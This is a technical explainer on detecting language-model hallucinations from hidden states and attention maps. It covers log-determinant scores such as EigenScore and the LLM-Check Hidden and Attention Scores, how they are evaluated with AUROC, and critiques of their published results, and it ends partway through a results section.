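# Training-free spectral and geometric scores for detecting hallucinations from a language model's hidden states

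## What are these scores computed from, and how are they judged?

Hallucination detection is the task of finding which of a large language model's answers are false or unsupported by the text the user supplied. These answers are as fluent as the model's other answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) mentions fabricated legal precedents and untrue facts in news articles among the consequences. Checking answers by hand is slow, and a database helps only with the facts it holds.

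Some detectors instead record the vectors and weights that the model computes while it processes an answer, arrange them in a matrix, and reduce the matrix to one score, usually through its eigenvalues or determinant. Their main attraction is that many of them need no examples of right and wrong answers, which cost money and may not resemble the questions that users ask later.

### What one run of the model exposes

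Software first splits a text into tokens, which are word pieces that are often three or four characters long. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that many of the early studies used, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

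*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) writes the step from layer l to the next as Hₗ₊₁ = Hₗ + Aₗ₊₁ + Mₗ₊₁. Hₗ is the matrix of hidden states after layer l, with one column per token. Mₗ₊₁ is the output of a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Aₗ₊₁ is the contribution of attention, the only part of the layer that lets one token's content affect another token's vector.

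Attention runs in several parallel heads, each of which computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for every token. The head takes the inner product of one token's query with another token's key, scales it, and applies the softmax function, which turns a row of these products into positive weights that sum to one. These weights form the head's attention map. Since a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, every entry above the diagonal is zero and the map is lower-triangular. For example, the third token's row might be 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, followed by zeros.

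A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. If the prompt and answer together have m tokens, the pass produces a matrix of m hidden states at every layer and an m-by-m attention map for each head. It also produces a probability for each possible next token at every position. For 200 tokens, the hidden states of Llama-2-7B alone contain about 26 million numbers.

In teacher forcing, a researcher feeds an existing prompt and answer through a model and records its internal states, whether or not that model wrote the answer. Later tokens cannot affect the states of earlier ones, so a model given the same prompt and its own finished answer reproduces the states it had while generating that answer. Sriramanan and colleagues also ran Llama-2-7B over summaries written by GPT-4, a closed model, and computed their scores from Llama's states. Those scores describe how Llama processes the summaries,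 and they indicate GPT-4's uncertainty only to the extent that the two models are uncertain about the same things.

The literature uses "black-box" in two senses. Sriramanan and colleagues apply it to this use of a substitute model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on the same answers, classifies a method as black-box if it needs only the output text, gray-box if it needs token probabilities, and white-box if it needs hidden states or attention maps.

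### From a matrix to a number

If the hidden states of m tokens are the columns of a matrix H, their Gram matrix HᵀH is an m-by-m table whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of states i and j. Its diagonal holds their squared lengths. A covariance matrix is computed similarly, but after subtracting the average, so it describes how the vectors scatter around their centre. The Hidden Score of Sriramanan and colleagues uses the Gram matrix of one text's tokens, while EigenScore, an earlier measure, uses the covariance of vectors from several answers to one question.

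An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch. A Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and a large one means that the vectors extend far along the corresponding direction. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues λ, so the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms:

log det(HᵀH) = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λₘ

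Geometrically, the determinant of a Gram matrix is the square of the volume that the vectors span, so the log-determinant is twice the log of that volume.

The log-determinant of a Gram matrix is low when the vectors are similar and high when they are spread out. For example, if two vectors have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is c, their Gram matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries and c in the other two, so its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, and its determinant is 1 − c². At c = 0.9, the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the determinant is 0.19, and its natural log is −1.66. At c = 0.2, they are close to perpendicular, the determinant is 0.96, and its log is −0.04.

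Small eigenvalues dominate the sum. At c = 0.9, the eigenvalue 1.9 adds 0.64, while the eigenvalue 0.1 subtracts 2.30. If the two vectors coincide, one eigenvalue is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Programmers prevent this by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal; Li and colleagues add 0.001 in their version of EigenScore.

The determinant depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Doubling both lengths multiplies the determinant by 16 and adds 2.77 to its log, more than the difference between the two cases above. The log also depends on the number of vectors, since each token contributes a term to the sum. Sriramanan and colleagues divide the sum by m to remove the explicit dependence on input length.

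The log-determinant is much simpler to compute for an attention map. The map is lower-triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and the log-determinant is the sum of the logs of each token's attention weight on itself. The Attention Score in the same paper uses this shortcut.

This arithmetic doesn't determine whether a high value indicates a right answer or a wrong one. With several sampled answers, it is fairly natural to link greater spread to error, because answers that disagree should give vectors that are further apart. A score computed from a single answer needs a separate argument for that link, because the answer's tokens differ from one another whether it is true or false.

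### Four families of detector

Detectors fall into four families according to what they need for each new answer and what someone has to prepare beforehand.

| Family | For each new answer | Beforehand | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass scores | One forward pass over the finished answer | No fitting | Hidden Score, Attention Score, perplexity |
| Unlabelled-data methods | One or two forward passes | A fit to texts without correctness labels | CCS, HaloScope |
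| Supervised probes | One forward pass | A fit to texts with correctness labels | SAPLMA |
| Sampling baselines | Several more answers to the same question, often 5 to 20 | No fitting, but often a second model to compare answers | Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT |

Perplexity, the oldest of these measures, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in hidden states that gives opposite readings for two contrasting versions of a statement. HaloScope looks for a subspace in the hidden states of a model's unlabelled answers, then trains a classifier on its own estimates of which answers are false. EigenScore is a spectral score of hidden states, but it requires several sampled answers and therefore has the computational overhead of a sampling baseline.

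Three methods in the table are the usual baselines. One is semantic entropy, for which Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same meaning. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster to get its probability p, then compute the entropy −Σ p log p over the clusters. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. The method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but misses errors that the model repeats every time.

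*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of an answer by sampling 20 further answers and measuring how far they support it. In one variant, a natural-language-inference model estimates the probability that each sampled answer contradicts the sentence, and the score is the average of these probabilities. Another variant uses BERTScore to measure the sentence's similarity to the closest sentence in each sample. Both variants need only text, so they also work on models available only through an API.

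In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, a supervised probe that applies a small feedforward network to the hidden states of one layer. They used 6,084 statements labelled true or false, on six topics such as cities and chemical elements. They trained the probe on all but one topic and tested it on the one left out, and its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. The statements came from tables and ChatGPT, so the two language models in the study processed them by teacher forcing rather than generating them.

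### How researchers label answers and measure a score

Testing a detector requires a set of answers, each labelled for accuracy. Human annotators are the most direct source of these labels, but they are expensive and imperfect. In the study by Manakul and colleagues, annotators labelled 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. For the 201 sentences that two people labelled, their agreement on whether a sentence was accurate or inaccurate had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

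Larger studies automate the verdict. One way is to compare the answer's wording with that of a reference answer and count the answer as correct if their similarity passes a threshold. The common measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. INSIDE, the paper that introduced EigenScore, used ROUGE-L or the similarity between sentence embeddings.

The alternative is to use another language model as a judge, which reads the question, the reference and the answer. Li and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini label each answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention", and also show it known wrong answers where a dataset has them. Overlap labels can count a correct answer as false if it is worded unusually, and *CHORD* (2026) gives this as its reason for using a judge. The choice of labels can also reverse a ranking. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025),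 perplexity performs better than a log-determinant score under ROUGE labels but worse under judge labels, for a Llama model on trivia questions.

Two judges can also treat abstentions differently. Li and colleagues exclude them from the evaluation, while *CHORD* groups them with correct answers. A detector that gives a high score to "I don't know" is therefore penalized in *CHORD* but not in Li and colleagues' evaluation.

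Once answers are labeled, most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores above a random correct one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100.

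AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold. Using the detector requires a threshold, and a detector with a respectable AUROC can catch few hallucinations when that threshold is strict. On a set of passages with human labels, the Attention Score that Sriramanan and colleagues computed with Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.72, but it caught only 15% of the hallucinated passages at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones.

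Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, whose values are not comparable with AUROC. Chance level on this measure is the share of positive cases in the data. About 73% of the sentences Manakul and colleagues collected contain an error, so a random score would get about 0.73 for detecting errors. The 0.83 they obtained from GPT-3's token probabilities is therefore a modest gain.

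### "Training-free" and "free of labels"

A training-free score fits no parameters, but labels may still have influenced its design. The simplest example is its sign, which determines whether high or low values are flagged as hallucinations. If hallucinations tend to have low log-determinants, a detector that flags high values might have an AUROC of 0.22, and reversing it would give 0.78. The obvious way to choose the direction is to check labelled answers.

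These scores also require choosing a layer. Sriramanan and colleagues report the Attention Score at layer 21 for Llama-2-7B, layer 19 for Vicuna-7B and layer 23 for Llama-3-8B, and they find that its performance varies widely between layers. If labelled answers are used to choose the layer, the published result is for a tuned score, and a user without labels may get worse results. A score is label-free only if its layer, sign and threshold all come from a fixed rule or from unlabelled data.

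Methods that learn from unlabelled data raise the same issue, as the code for Li and colleagues' benchmark shows. Its version of CCS learns a direction without labels, then uses the training labels to decide which end of it means "hallucination". Its version of HaloScope uses labels more extensively. It tries up to 15 principal components (the directions along which the hidden states vary most) and 17 thresholds, and keeps the settings with the best AUROC on labelled training answers.

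Li and colleagues tested MIND, another hidden-state detector, as a classifier trained on labelled answers, because its original method of constructing training data was tied to one particular setting. Its average AUROC of 0.75 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.57 for CCS, is therefore a supervised probe's result, although the benchmark's overview lists MIND as unsupervised.

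## How does disagreement among sampled answers become a log-determinant score?

If a language model has learned the answer to a question, several sampled answers should be much the same. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT measure this agreement by comparing the answers' texts. EigenScore, from *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compares the answers' hidden states instead, so it needs no second model to judge whether two texts agree.

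### Computing EigenScore

The computation has five steps:

1. Sample K answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues use K = 10 and a temperature of 0.5, a setting that controls how random the sampling is.
2. From each answer, take the hidden state of the last token in the model's middle layer. This vector is the answer's embedding, and the K embeddings are the columns of a matrix Z.
3. Compute the K-by-K covariance matrix Σ = ZᵀJZ, where J is a centring matrix.
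4. Add a small constant α to each diagonal entry. In the paper, α = 0.001.
5. Average the logarithms of the K eigenvalues: EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K)(log λ₁ + … + log λ_K).

A high score means the answers are spread out, so the detector flags a likely hallucination. Chen and colleagues justify the logarithm by its link to the entropy of a Gaussian distribution. They chose the embedding empirically. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, middle layers worked much better than early or final ones, and the last token worked better than an average over all tokens.

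Suppose, for example, that three answers have embeddings of length one, and every pair of embeddings has the same cosine c. Without centring or α, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and c everywhere else, so its eigenvalues are 1 + 2c, 1 − c and 1 − c. The first reflects what the answers have in common, and the other two reflect their differences.

| Three answers | Eigenvalues | Mean natural log |
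|---|---|---|
| Quite different (c = 0.30) | 1.60, 0.70, 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Nearly the same (c = 0.95) | 2.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −1.64 |
| Identical, with α = 0.001 | 3.001, 0.001, 0.001 | −4.24 |

The lowest score, which identical answers receive, depends on α. With α = 10⁻¹⁰, three identical answers would score −14.98. A smaller α therefore makes exact repetition affect the score more, relative to finer differences between answers.

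### Centring over features or over answers

The covariance formula in *INSIDE* centres over features: its centring matrix has one row and column for each coordinate of the hidden state, so it subtracts from each embedding the mean of that embedding's own coordinates. The usual method is to centre over answers, which subtracts the average of the K embeddings from each of them. Only centring over answers removes a component that all the answers share, such as the topic of the question. In the example above, it would turn the eigenvalue 1 + 2c into zero and leave the other two unchanged.

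The eigenvalues that Chen and colleagues print for individual questions confirm this reading. For ten identical answers, they give one eigenvalue of 5.23 and nine of 0.001, whereas centring over answers would have made all ten equal to 0.001. The shared component probably has little direct effect on the ranking through this first eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue ranges from about 2 to 5 in the printed cases, which changes the score by only 0.04, while the scores themselves run from −2.67 to −1.05. (These scores use base-10 logarithms, which rescale the values without changing their order.)

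### What the score gains over clustering, and what it misses

Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different. An even split between 1968 and 1969 gives the same entropy as an even split between 1969 and 1492. A log-determinant can reflect how far apart the answers are, as long as the embeddings place similar answers close together.

EigenScore partly counts distinct wordings. Chen and colleagues say that embeddings solve the problem of answers that differ in wording but not in meaning, but their own examples only partly support this. Identical answers have identical embeddings, so every repetition leaves another eigenvalue at the floor. In nearly all the examples they print, the number of eigenvalues above the floor equals the number of differently worded answers. For example, the samples "britain", "england" and "great britain" produce three such eigenvalues. Adding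 an article also raised the score about as much as naming a different singer. Ten identical answers score −2.63, a set divided between "substitute" and "a substitute" scores −2.40, and a set that repeats "freddie mercury" with a single "claire torry" scores −2.38.

The score fails most seriously when the model repeats one wrong answer. Asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" in all ten samples, although the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Asked about the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, it gave the correct answer, "electors", every time. Both sets of answers scored −2.63, so no threshold can separate them. Their perplexities were also nearly the same, at 0.366 for the wrong answer and 0.361 for the right one.

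### Feature clipping

Chen and colleagues responded to this problem with feature clipping. They noticed many extreme values in the hidden states of LLaMA-7B's second-to-last layer and suspected that these make the model overconfident. Their method keeps a memory bank of 3,000 token embeddings and uses it to set cut-offs for the largest and smallest 0.2% of values in each coordinate. During generation, it replaces any value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself. This changes which answers the model produces but not the formula for the score.

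The measured gains from clipping are small. With the paper's similarity-based labels, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC for LLaMA-7B from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA and from 0.759 to 0.765 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. For OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, the gains were 0.012 and 0.008. The gains also depend on how the cut-offs are set. Computing them from the current input alone gave LLaMA-7B an AUROC of 0.781 on CoQA and 0.748 on Natural Questions, both lower than without clipping.

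These averages cover all questions, so they cannot show whether clipping helps with repeated errors in particular. The paper illustrates that claim with three questions, and they are poor evidence for it:

- For the singer on Pink Floyd's "The Great Gig in the Sky", the model repeated "freddie mercury" instead of Clare Torry. Clipping raised the score from −2.63 to −2.38, still well below the detection threshold of −1.74.
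- For the top five wine-producing states, the model repeated "California". Clipping added Washington, New York and Michigan to the samples and raised the score to −1.32, so the detector flagged the answer. However, the reference answer is "Washington" alone, and California produces more wine than any other state.
- For the question "who are you in assassin's creed 4", the model repeated "Edward Kenway". Clipping raised the score to −1.68, and the detector flagged this answer too. The reference answer is "third-person perspective", but Edward Kenway is in fact the game's main character.

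The one clear hallucination therefore went undetected, and in the two "successes" the model became less consistent about answers that were at least partly right. Some later comparisons, such as *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), report EigenScore without clipping.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four question sets. CoQA and SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer, while the model has to answer Natural Questions and TriviaQA without one.

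Under the similarity label, an answer counts as correct if its cosine similarity to the reference, computed with a separate sentence encoder, is above 0.9. Under the ROUGE-L label, it counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.5. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-7B, with the similarity label first and the ROUGE-L label second.

| Method | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
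| Energy | 0.517 / 0.547 | 0.451 / 0.476 | 0.643 / 0.648 | 0.668 / 0.671 |
| Perplexity | 0.641 / 0.683 | 0.575 / 0.600 | 0.740 / 0.747 | 0.836 / 0.836 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.687 / 0.736 | 0.701 / 0.709 | 0.728 / 0.737 | 0.834 / 0.832 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 / 0.778 | 0.749 / 0.764 | 0.738 / 0.759 | 0.826 / 0.840 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 / 0.808 | 0.815 / 0.812 | 0.765 / 0.771 | 0.827 / 0.829 |

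Energy is a score borrowed from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Length-normalized entropy averages the negative log-probability per token over the sampled answers, and lexical similarity averages the ROUGE-L overlap between pairs of answers.

EigenScore did best on three of the four sets, and results were broadly similar for the other two models. On TriviaQA, where most answers are only one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better with a single answer than EigenScore did with ten.

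Two details make the advantage look larger than it was. First, only the EigenScore row includes feature clipping. When both methods use clipping, the gap between EigenScore and lexical similarity on CoQA falls from 0.056 to 0.038 under the similarity label. Second, the gap depends on how strict the labels are. At a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7, EigenScore led lexical similarity on CoQA by 0.835 to 0.793, but at a threshold of 0.3 the lead was only 0.764 to 0.758.

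The comparison with semantic entropy was weaker still, because Chen and colleagues copied its results from another paper. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B and ROUGE-L labels, they list 0.682 for semantic entropy and 0.757 for EigenScore. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran both methods themselves in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, using four question sets and ten answers per question. EigenScore's average AUROC was 0.762 on Llama-2-7B, 0.752 on Llama-2-13B and 0.771 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.759, 0.750 and 0.774 for semantic entropy. EigenScore's large advantage disappeared in this direct comparison, although it still doesn't need an entailment model.

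### Successors based on the volume of answer embeddings

Later methods still measure how much space the answers occupy, but change the vectors, the matrix or the formula. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses "semantic volume" as a general name for these scores and lists variants that use a covariance matrix, a matrix of cosines or a Gram matrix.

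The name comes from *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which takes its embeddings from a separate sentence encoder and so works on models available only through an API. The method samples 20 answers, scales their embeddings to length one, projects them onto 20 principal components, and computes log det(VᵀV + εI), where V holds the projected embeddings and ε = 10⁻¹⁰. On 5,000 TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.2-1B, half of them hallucinated according to ROUGE-L, the method's AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. The experiment did not include EigenScore, so it does not show whether an outside encoder is better than the model's own hidden states.

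Li, Yu and colleagues also used the score to find ambiguous questions. They had a language model write 20 variations of each question and measured the spread of those variations. On a balanced set, this method was 58% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

A volume measured from the origin depends partly on what all the answers have in common. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a score called Geometric Volume. The method finds a few extreme points, called archetypes, that roughly enclose the answer embeddings, then measures the volume of the solid with these points as corners, using a Gram determinant of the differences between corners. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves these differences unchanged. For the three equally spaced embeddings in the earlier example, the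 ordinary Gram determinant is (1 + 2c)(1 − c)², while the determinant of the differences is 3(1 − c)², so the constant 3 replaces the factor 1 + 2c, which reflected the shared component.

Phillips and colleagues also argue that their measure is tighter than Semantic Volume, because a parallelepiped is m! times larger than the solid with corners at the ends of the same m edges. This matters less in practice, because if the number of archetypes is fixed, the factor of m! adds the same constant to every question's log-volume and cannot affect AUROC.

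Wang and colleagues replace the log-determinant with an effective rank, which needs no α. They take the singular values of the embedding matrix, which are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, scale them to sum to one, and take the exponential of their entropy. The result can be read as an effective number of different answers. For the three embeddings above, it is 1.93 at c = 0.95, 2.94 at c = 0.30, and exactly 1 if the answers are identical. (Using the eigenvalues themselves would give 1.18 at c = 0.95.) The effective rank's average AUROC exceeded EigenScore's by only 0.002 to 0.006 on the three models.

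*Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a matrix of the costs of transforming one sampled answer into another. Its eigenvalue score averaged an AUROC 0.02 to 0.07 higher than EigenScore's in four sets of results. The versions that worked best give more weight to the number of sizeable eigenvalues than to their sum. This fits the *INSIDE* cases, where much of the signal came from how many distinct answers the model gave.

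Another line of work combines volume with token probabilities. For models that also process images, audio or video, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, add two terms:

V = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (a/k) Σ(1 − pᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, the rows of Φ are their embeddings, pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to answer i, and a sets the balance between the terms. Across eight sets of questions about images, audio and video, the score's average AUROC was 0.818, compared with 0.807 for EigenScore and 0.787 for semantic entropy. The probability term also ties the score more closely to the input. Removing the image while keeping the answers fixed hardly changed EigenScore's AUROC, which suggests that EigenScore measured only how much the answers differed, not whether they matched the image. *FUSE* (2026) also uses token probabilities to weight each answer's contribution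 to a log-determinant.

None of these changes solves the problem of repeated wrong answers. Lau and colleagues state that their score cannot detect an error the model makes consistently and with high probability, because both terms are then low. Li, Yu and colleagues say that confident errors are outside the scope of their method.

Dispersion also doesn't work equally well on all inputs. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested two dispersion measures, including a Semantic Volume centred over answers, with six answers per question from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and MiniCPM-o 4.5. On audio questions, scores based on agreement between answers tended to rank wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones, and a simple dispersion measure corrected this. On questions that combined sound and images, dispersion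 performed at chance level.

### The cost of sampling

With ten answers, clipping and EigenScore together added only 0.06 seconds per question on an Nvidia A100 processor. Most of the computation goes into generating several answers to each question. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, performance improved until K, the number of answers, reached about 15 and then levelled off. They suggest K = 20 as the best compromise.

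Fewer answers may be enough for some tasks. On a set of questions about images, Lau and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.85 from two answers and 0.87 from five, while the best single-answer baseline reached 0.63. Sometimes the score also requires no extra sampling. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies EigenScore to generated programs and notes that many coding systems already sample several candidates.

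Sampling ten answers is harder to justify for a chatbot that writes one long reply. Because EigenScore needs those samples, it is a predecessor of the single-pass scores. Sriramanan and colleagues kept the mean log-determinant but applied it to the token embeddings within a single response, as described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025).

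## How can a single forward pass give a score?

Sriramanan and colleagues observe that a model that gives a false answer often gives the true one when it answers the same question again. They infer that the model has some of the relevant knowledge, so its internal states should differ between false and true text even when it processes a single answer. Their method, LLM-Check, computes several scores from those states. The argument gives a reason to expect some difference, but it doesn't establish whether each score should be higher or lower for false text.

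### The Hidden Score

The model processes the prompt and the answer as one text of m tokens, by teacher forcing. If the matrix H of hidden states at one layer has singular values σ₁ to σₘ, then:

Hidden Score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (1/m) Σ log σᵢ² = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ

The earlier pair of unit-length states, with a cosine of 0.9, has a log-determinant of −1.66, which gives a score of −0.83. The detector flags high scores, which mean the token states span a large volume.

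The formula resembles EigenScore's, but its vectors represent the tokens of one text instead of several sampled answers, so two answers to the same question can get different scores. Sriramanan and colleagues also leave the matrix uncentred. They tried the centring from *INSIDE* and saw no noticeable difference, which is plausible because that centring removes only one direction from a 4,096-dimensional space.

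Each new token multiplies the determinant by the squared distance between that token's state and the nearest linear combination of the earlier states. In the example above, the second state contributes a factor of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The Hidden Score is an average of how much each token's state differs from everything before it, so repetition lowers the score and variety raises it, whether or not the text is true. If a text has more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, some states must be linear combinations of others, and the score is finite only if a small constant is added to the diagonal.

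The average also includes terms for the prompt's tokens. These tokens come before the answer, so their terms are the same whatever the answer is. With a 150-token prompt and a 50-token answer, three quarters of the terms contain no information about the answer.

### The Attention Score

The Attention Score takes the log of each token's attention weight on itself, Aⱼⱼ, and averages it over all tokens and over the layer's heads. It needs no eigenvalue decomposition because the attention map A is lower-triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. This follows because the determinant of A − λI is the product of the terms Aⱼⱼ − λ, which is zero only when λ equals a diagonal entry.

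For example, take this map of three tokens:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The diagonal entries are 1, 0.3 and 0.2, and their natural logs are 0, −1.20 and −1.61, so the score is −0.94. If the second and third tokens' weights on themselves were 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the score would rise to −0.40. Only the diagonal entries affect the score, so shifting the third token's weight of 0.5 from the first token to the second would not change it.

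Sriramanan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of hallucination, so their detector associates errors with tokens that attend more to themselves. In their example, Llama-2-7B processed two nearly identical passages about a dinosaur documentary, with reference texts in the prompt. The mean log weight was −5.42 for the invented title, "The Song of Big Al", and −5.85 for the real title, "The Ballad of Big Al". It was −5.83 for the wrong broadcaster, "The National Geographic Channel", and −6.60 for the correct one, "The Discovery Channel". One possible reason is that a correct phrase also occurs in the references, so its tokens can attend to the earlier occurrence.

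The wrong word doesn't always have the higher value. In a third pair, the passage with "Tyrannosaurus" averaged −5.62 and the passage with the correct "Allosaurus" averaged −5.91, but most of that gap came from the words after the name. The pieces of the wrong name averaged −5.57, slightly below the −5.41 for the correct name. The score may therefore rise after an error without locating it.

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reverses the sign, treating strong self-attention as evidence of coherent reasoning and weak self-attention as evidence of hallucination. It also treats low hidden-state scores as suspicious, and chooses the threshold and layer for its attention score on validation data. This interpretation and the opposite one both sound reasonable, so there is good reason to distrust the sign until someone has checked it on labelled answers.

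### Matrix entropy and effective rank

The same Gram matrix gives other measures of spread. Matrix entropy divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, so that the results qᵢ sum to one, and then takes their entropy:

Matrix entropy = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applied this entropy to the tokens of a prompt to study how different layers compress text. The exponential of the entropy is the effective rank, which can be read as the number of directions the states substantially occupy. It is 1 if all states lie along one line and m if m states spread equally over m directions.

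For two vectors of length one, the effective rank is 1.22 when their cosine is 0.9 and 1.96 when it is 0.2. The log-determinant ranks the two cases in the same order, but the measures can behave quite differently:

- Doubling every vector's length raises the log-determinant but leaves the effective rank unchanged.
- Reducing the smaller eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.001, with the larger one at 1.9, lowers the log-determinant from −1.66 to −6.27. The effective rank falls only from 1.22 to 1.00.

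Matrix entropy thus depends mainly on the large eigenvalues, while the Hidden Score depends heavily on the small ones.

Wang and colleagues compute effective rank for sampled answers from singular values instead of eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli introduced the term with that formula in *The Effective Rank*, according to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Squaring the singular values gives the largest ones a greater share of the total, so the eigenvalue version is never larger. Skean and colleagues state that effective rank is at most the exponential of matrix entropy. The two are equal when effective rank is computed from eigenvalues, but with Roy and Vetterli's singular values, effective rank is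 at least the exponential of matrix entropy.

### Results on FAVA-Annotation

The main test of LLM-Check used FAVA-Annotation, a collection of passages in which human annotators marked several kinds of error. Sriramanan and colleagues took 167 passages with at least one marked error and 167 with none. Other language models had written the passages, so Llama-2-7B processed them by teacher forcing.

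| Method, with Llama-2-7B | AUROC | Share of hallucinated passages caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.723 | 15.0% |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 0.590 | 13.2% |
| Hidden Score | 0.584 | 12.0% |
| Windowed entropy | 0.569 | 3.0% |
| Mean entropy | 0.538 | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 3.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 0.501 | not reported |

Mean entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, calculated from the 50 most likely tokens at each position. Windowed entropy is the highest average over any one stretch of the text.

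The Attention Score was clearly the best, even allowing for the paper's choice to report each score at its best layer. It also led on Vicuna-7B (0.717) and Llama-3-8B (0.682). The Hidden Score's results cannot be distinguished from those of INSIDE or windowed entropy, because with 167 passages in each class, an AUROC near 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.03.

The table is a poor test of the two sampling baselines, SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE. Their 20 extra answers per prompt came from GPT-3, which hadn't written the passages, and Llama-2-7B was the judge for SelfCheckGPT. INSIDE measures only how much the sampled answers differ, without using the passage. The table therefore doesn't show how sampling performs when a model checks its own answers.

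The published results also probably contain an error. The AUROC, accuracy and detection rates for perplexity and both entropy scores are identical to two decimal places on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Two different models are very unlikely to produce nine matching figures, so one set may have been copied from the other.

The ranking of the two spectral scores changes with the kind of error. Sriramanan and colleagues also built a balanced set for each of five kinds:

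| Error marked in the passage | Passages | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented thing or concept | 120 | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.690 |
| Wrong entity | 374 | 0.679 | 0.646 | 0.601 |
| Unverifiable claim | 174 | 0.633 | 0.678 | 0.493 |
| Wrong relation | 50 | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.581 |
| Subjective statement | 182 | 0.563 | 0.671 | 0.484 |

The Hidden Score did better on invented things and wrong entities, which are closest to what most people mean by a hallucination. The Attention Score's overall lead comes partly from subjective and unverifiable statements, some of which may be true. Perplexity works in opposite directions for wrong entities and wrong relations, so no single threshold works for both.

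A logistic regression trained on all the scores gave no appreciable gain over the Attention Score alone. Classifiers trained on the hidden states reached only 0.56 to 0.57, but they had just over 200 training passages, a small sample for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

### Results on the SelfCheckGPT sentences

Sriramanan and colleagues also scored the GPT-3 sentences from the SelfCheckGPT study. Each input included the earlier sentences of the passage and a line naming its subject. They again measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance level is 0.73.

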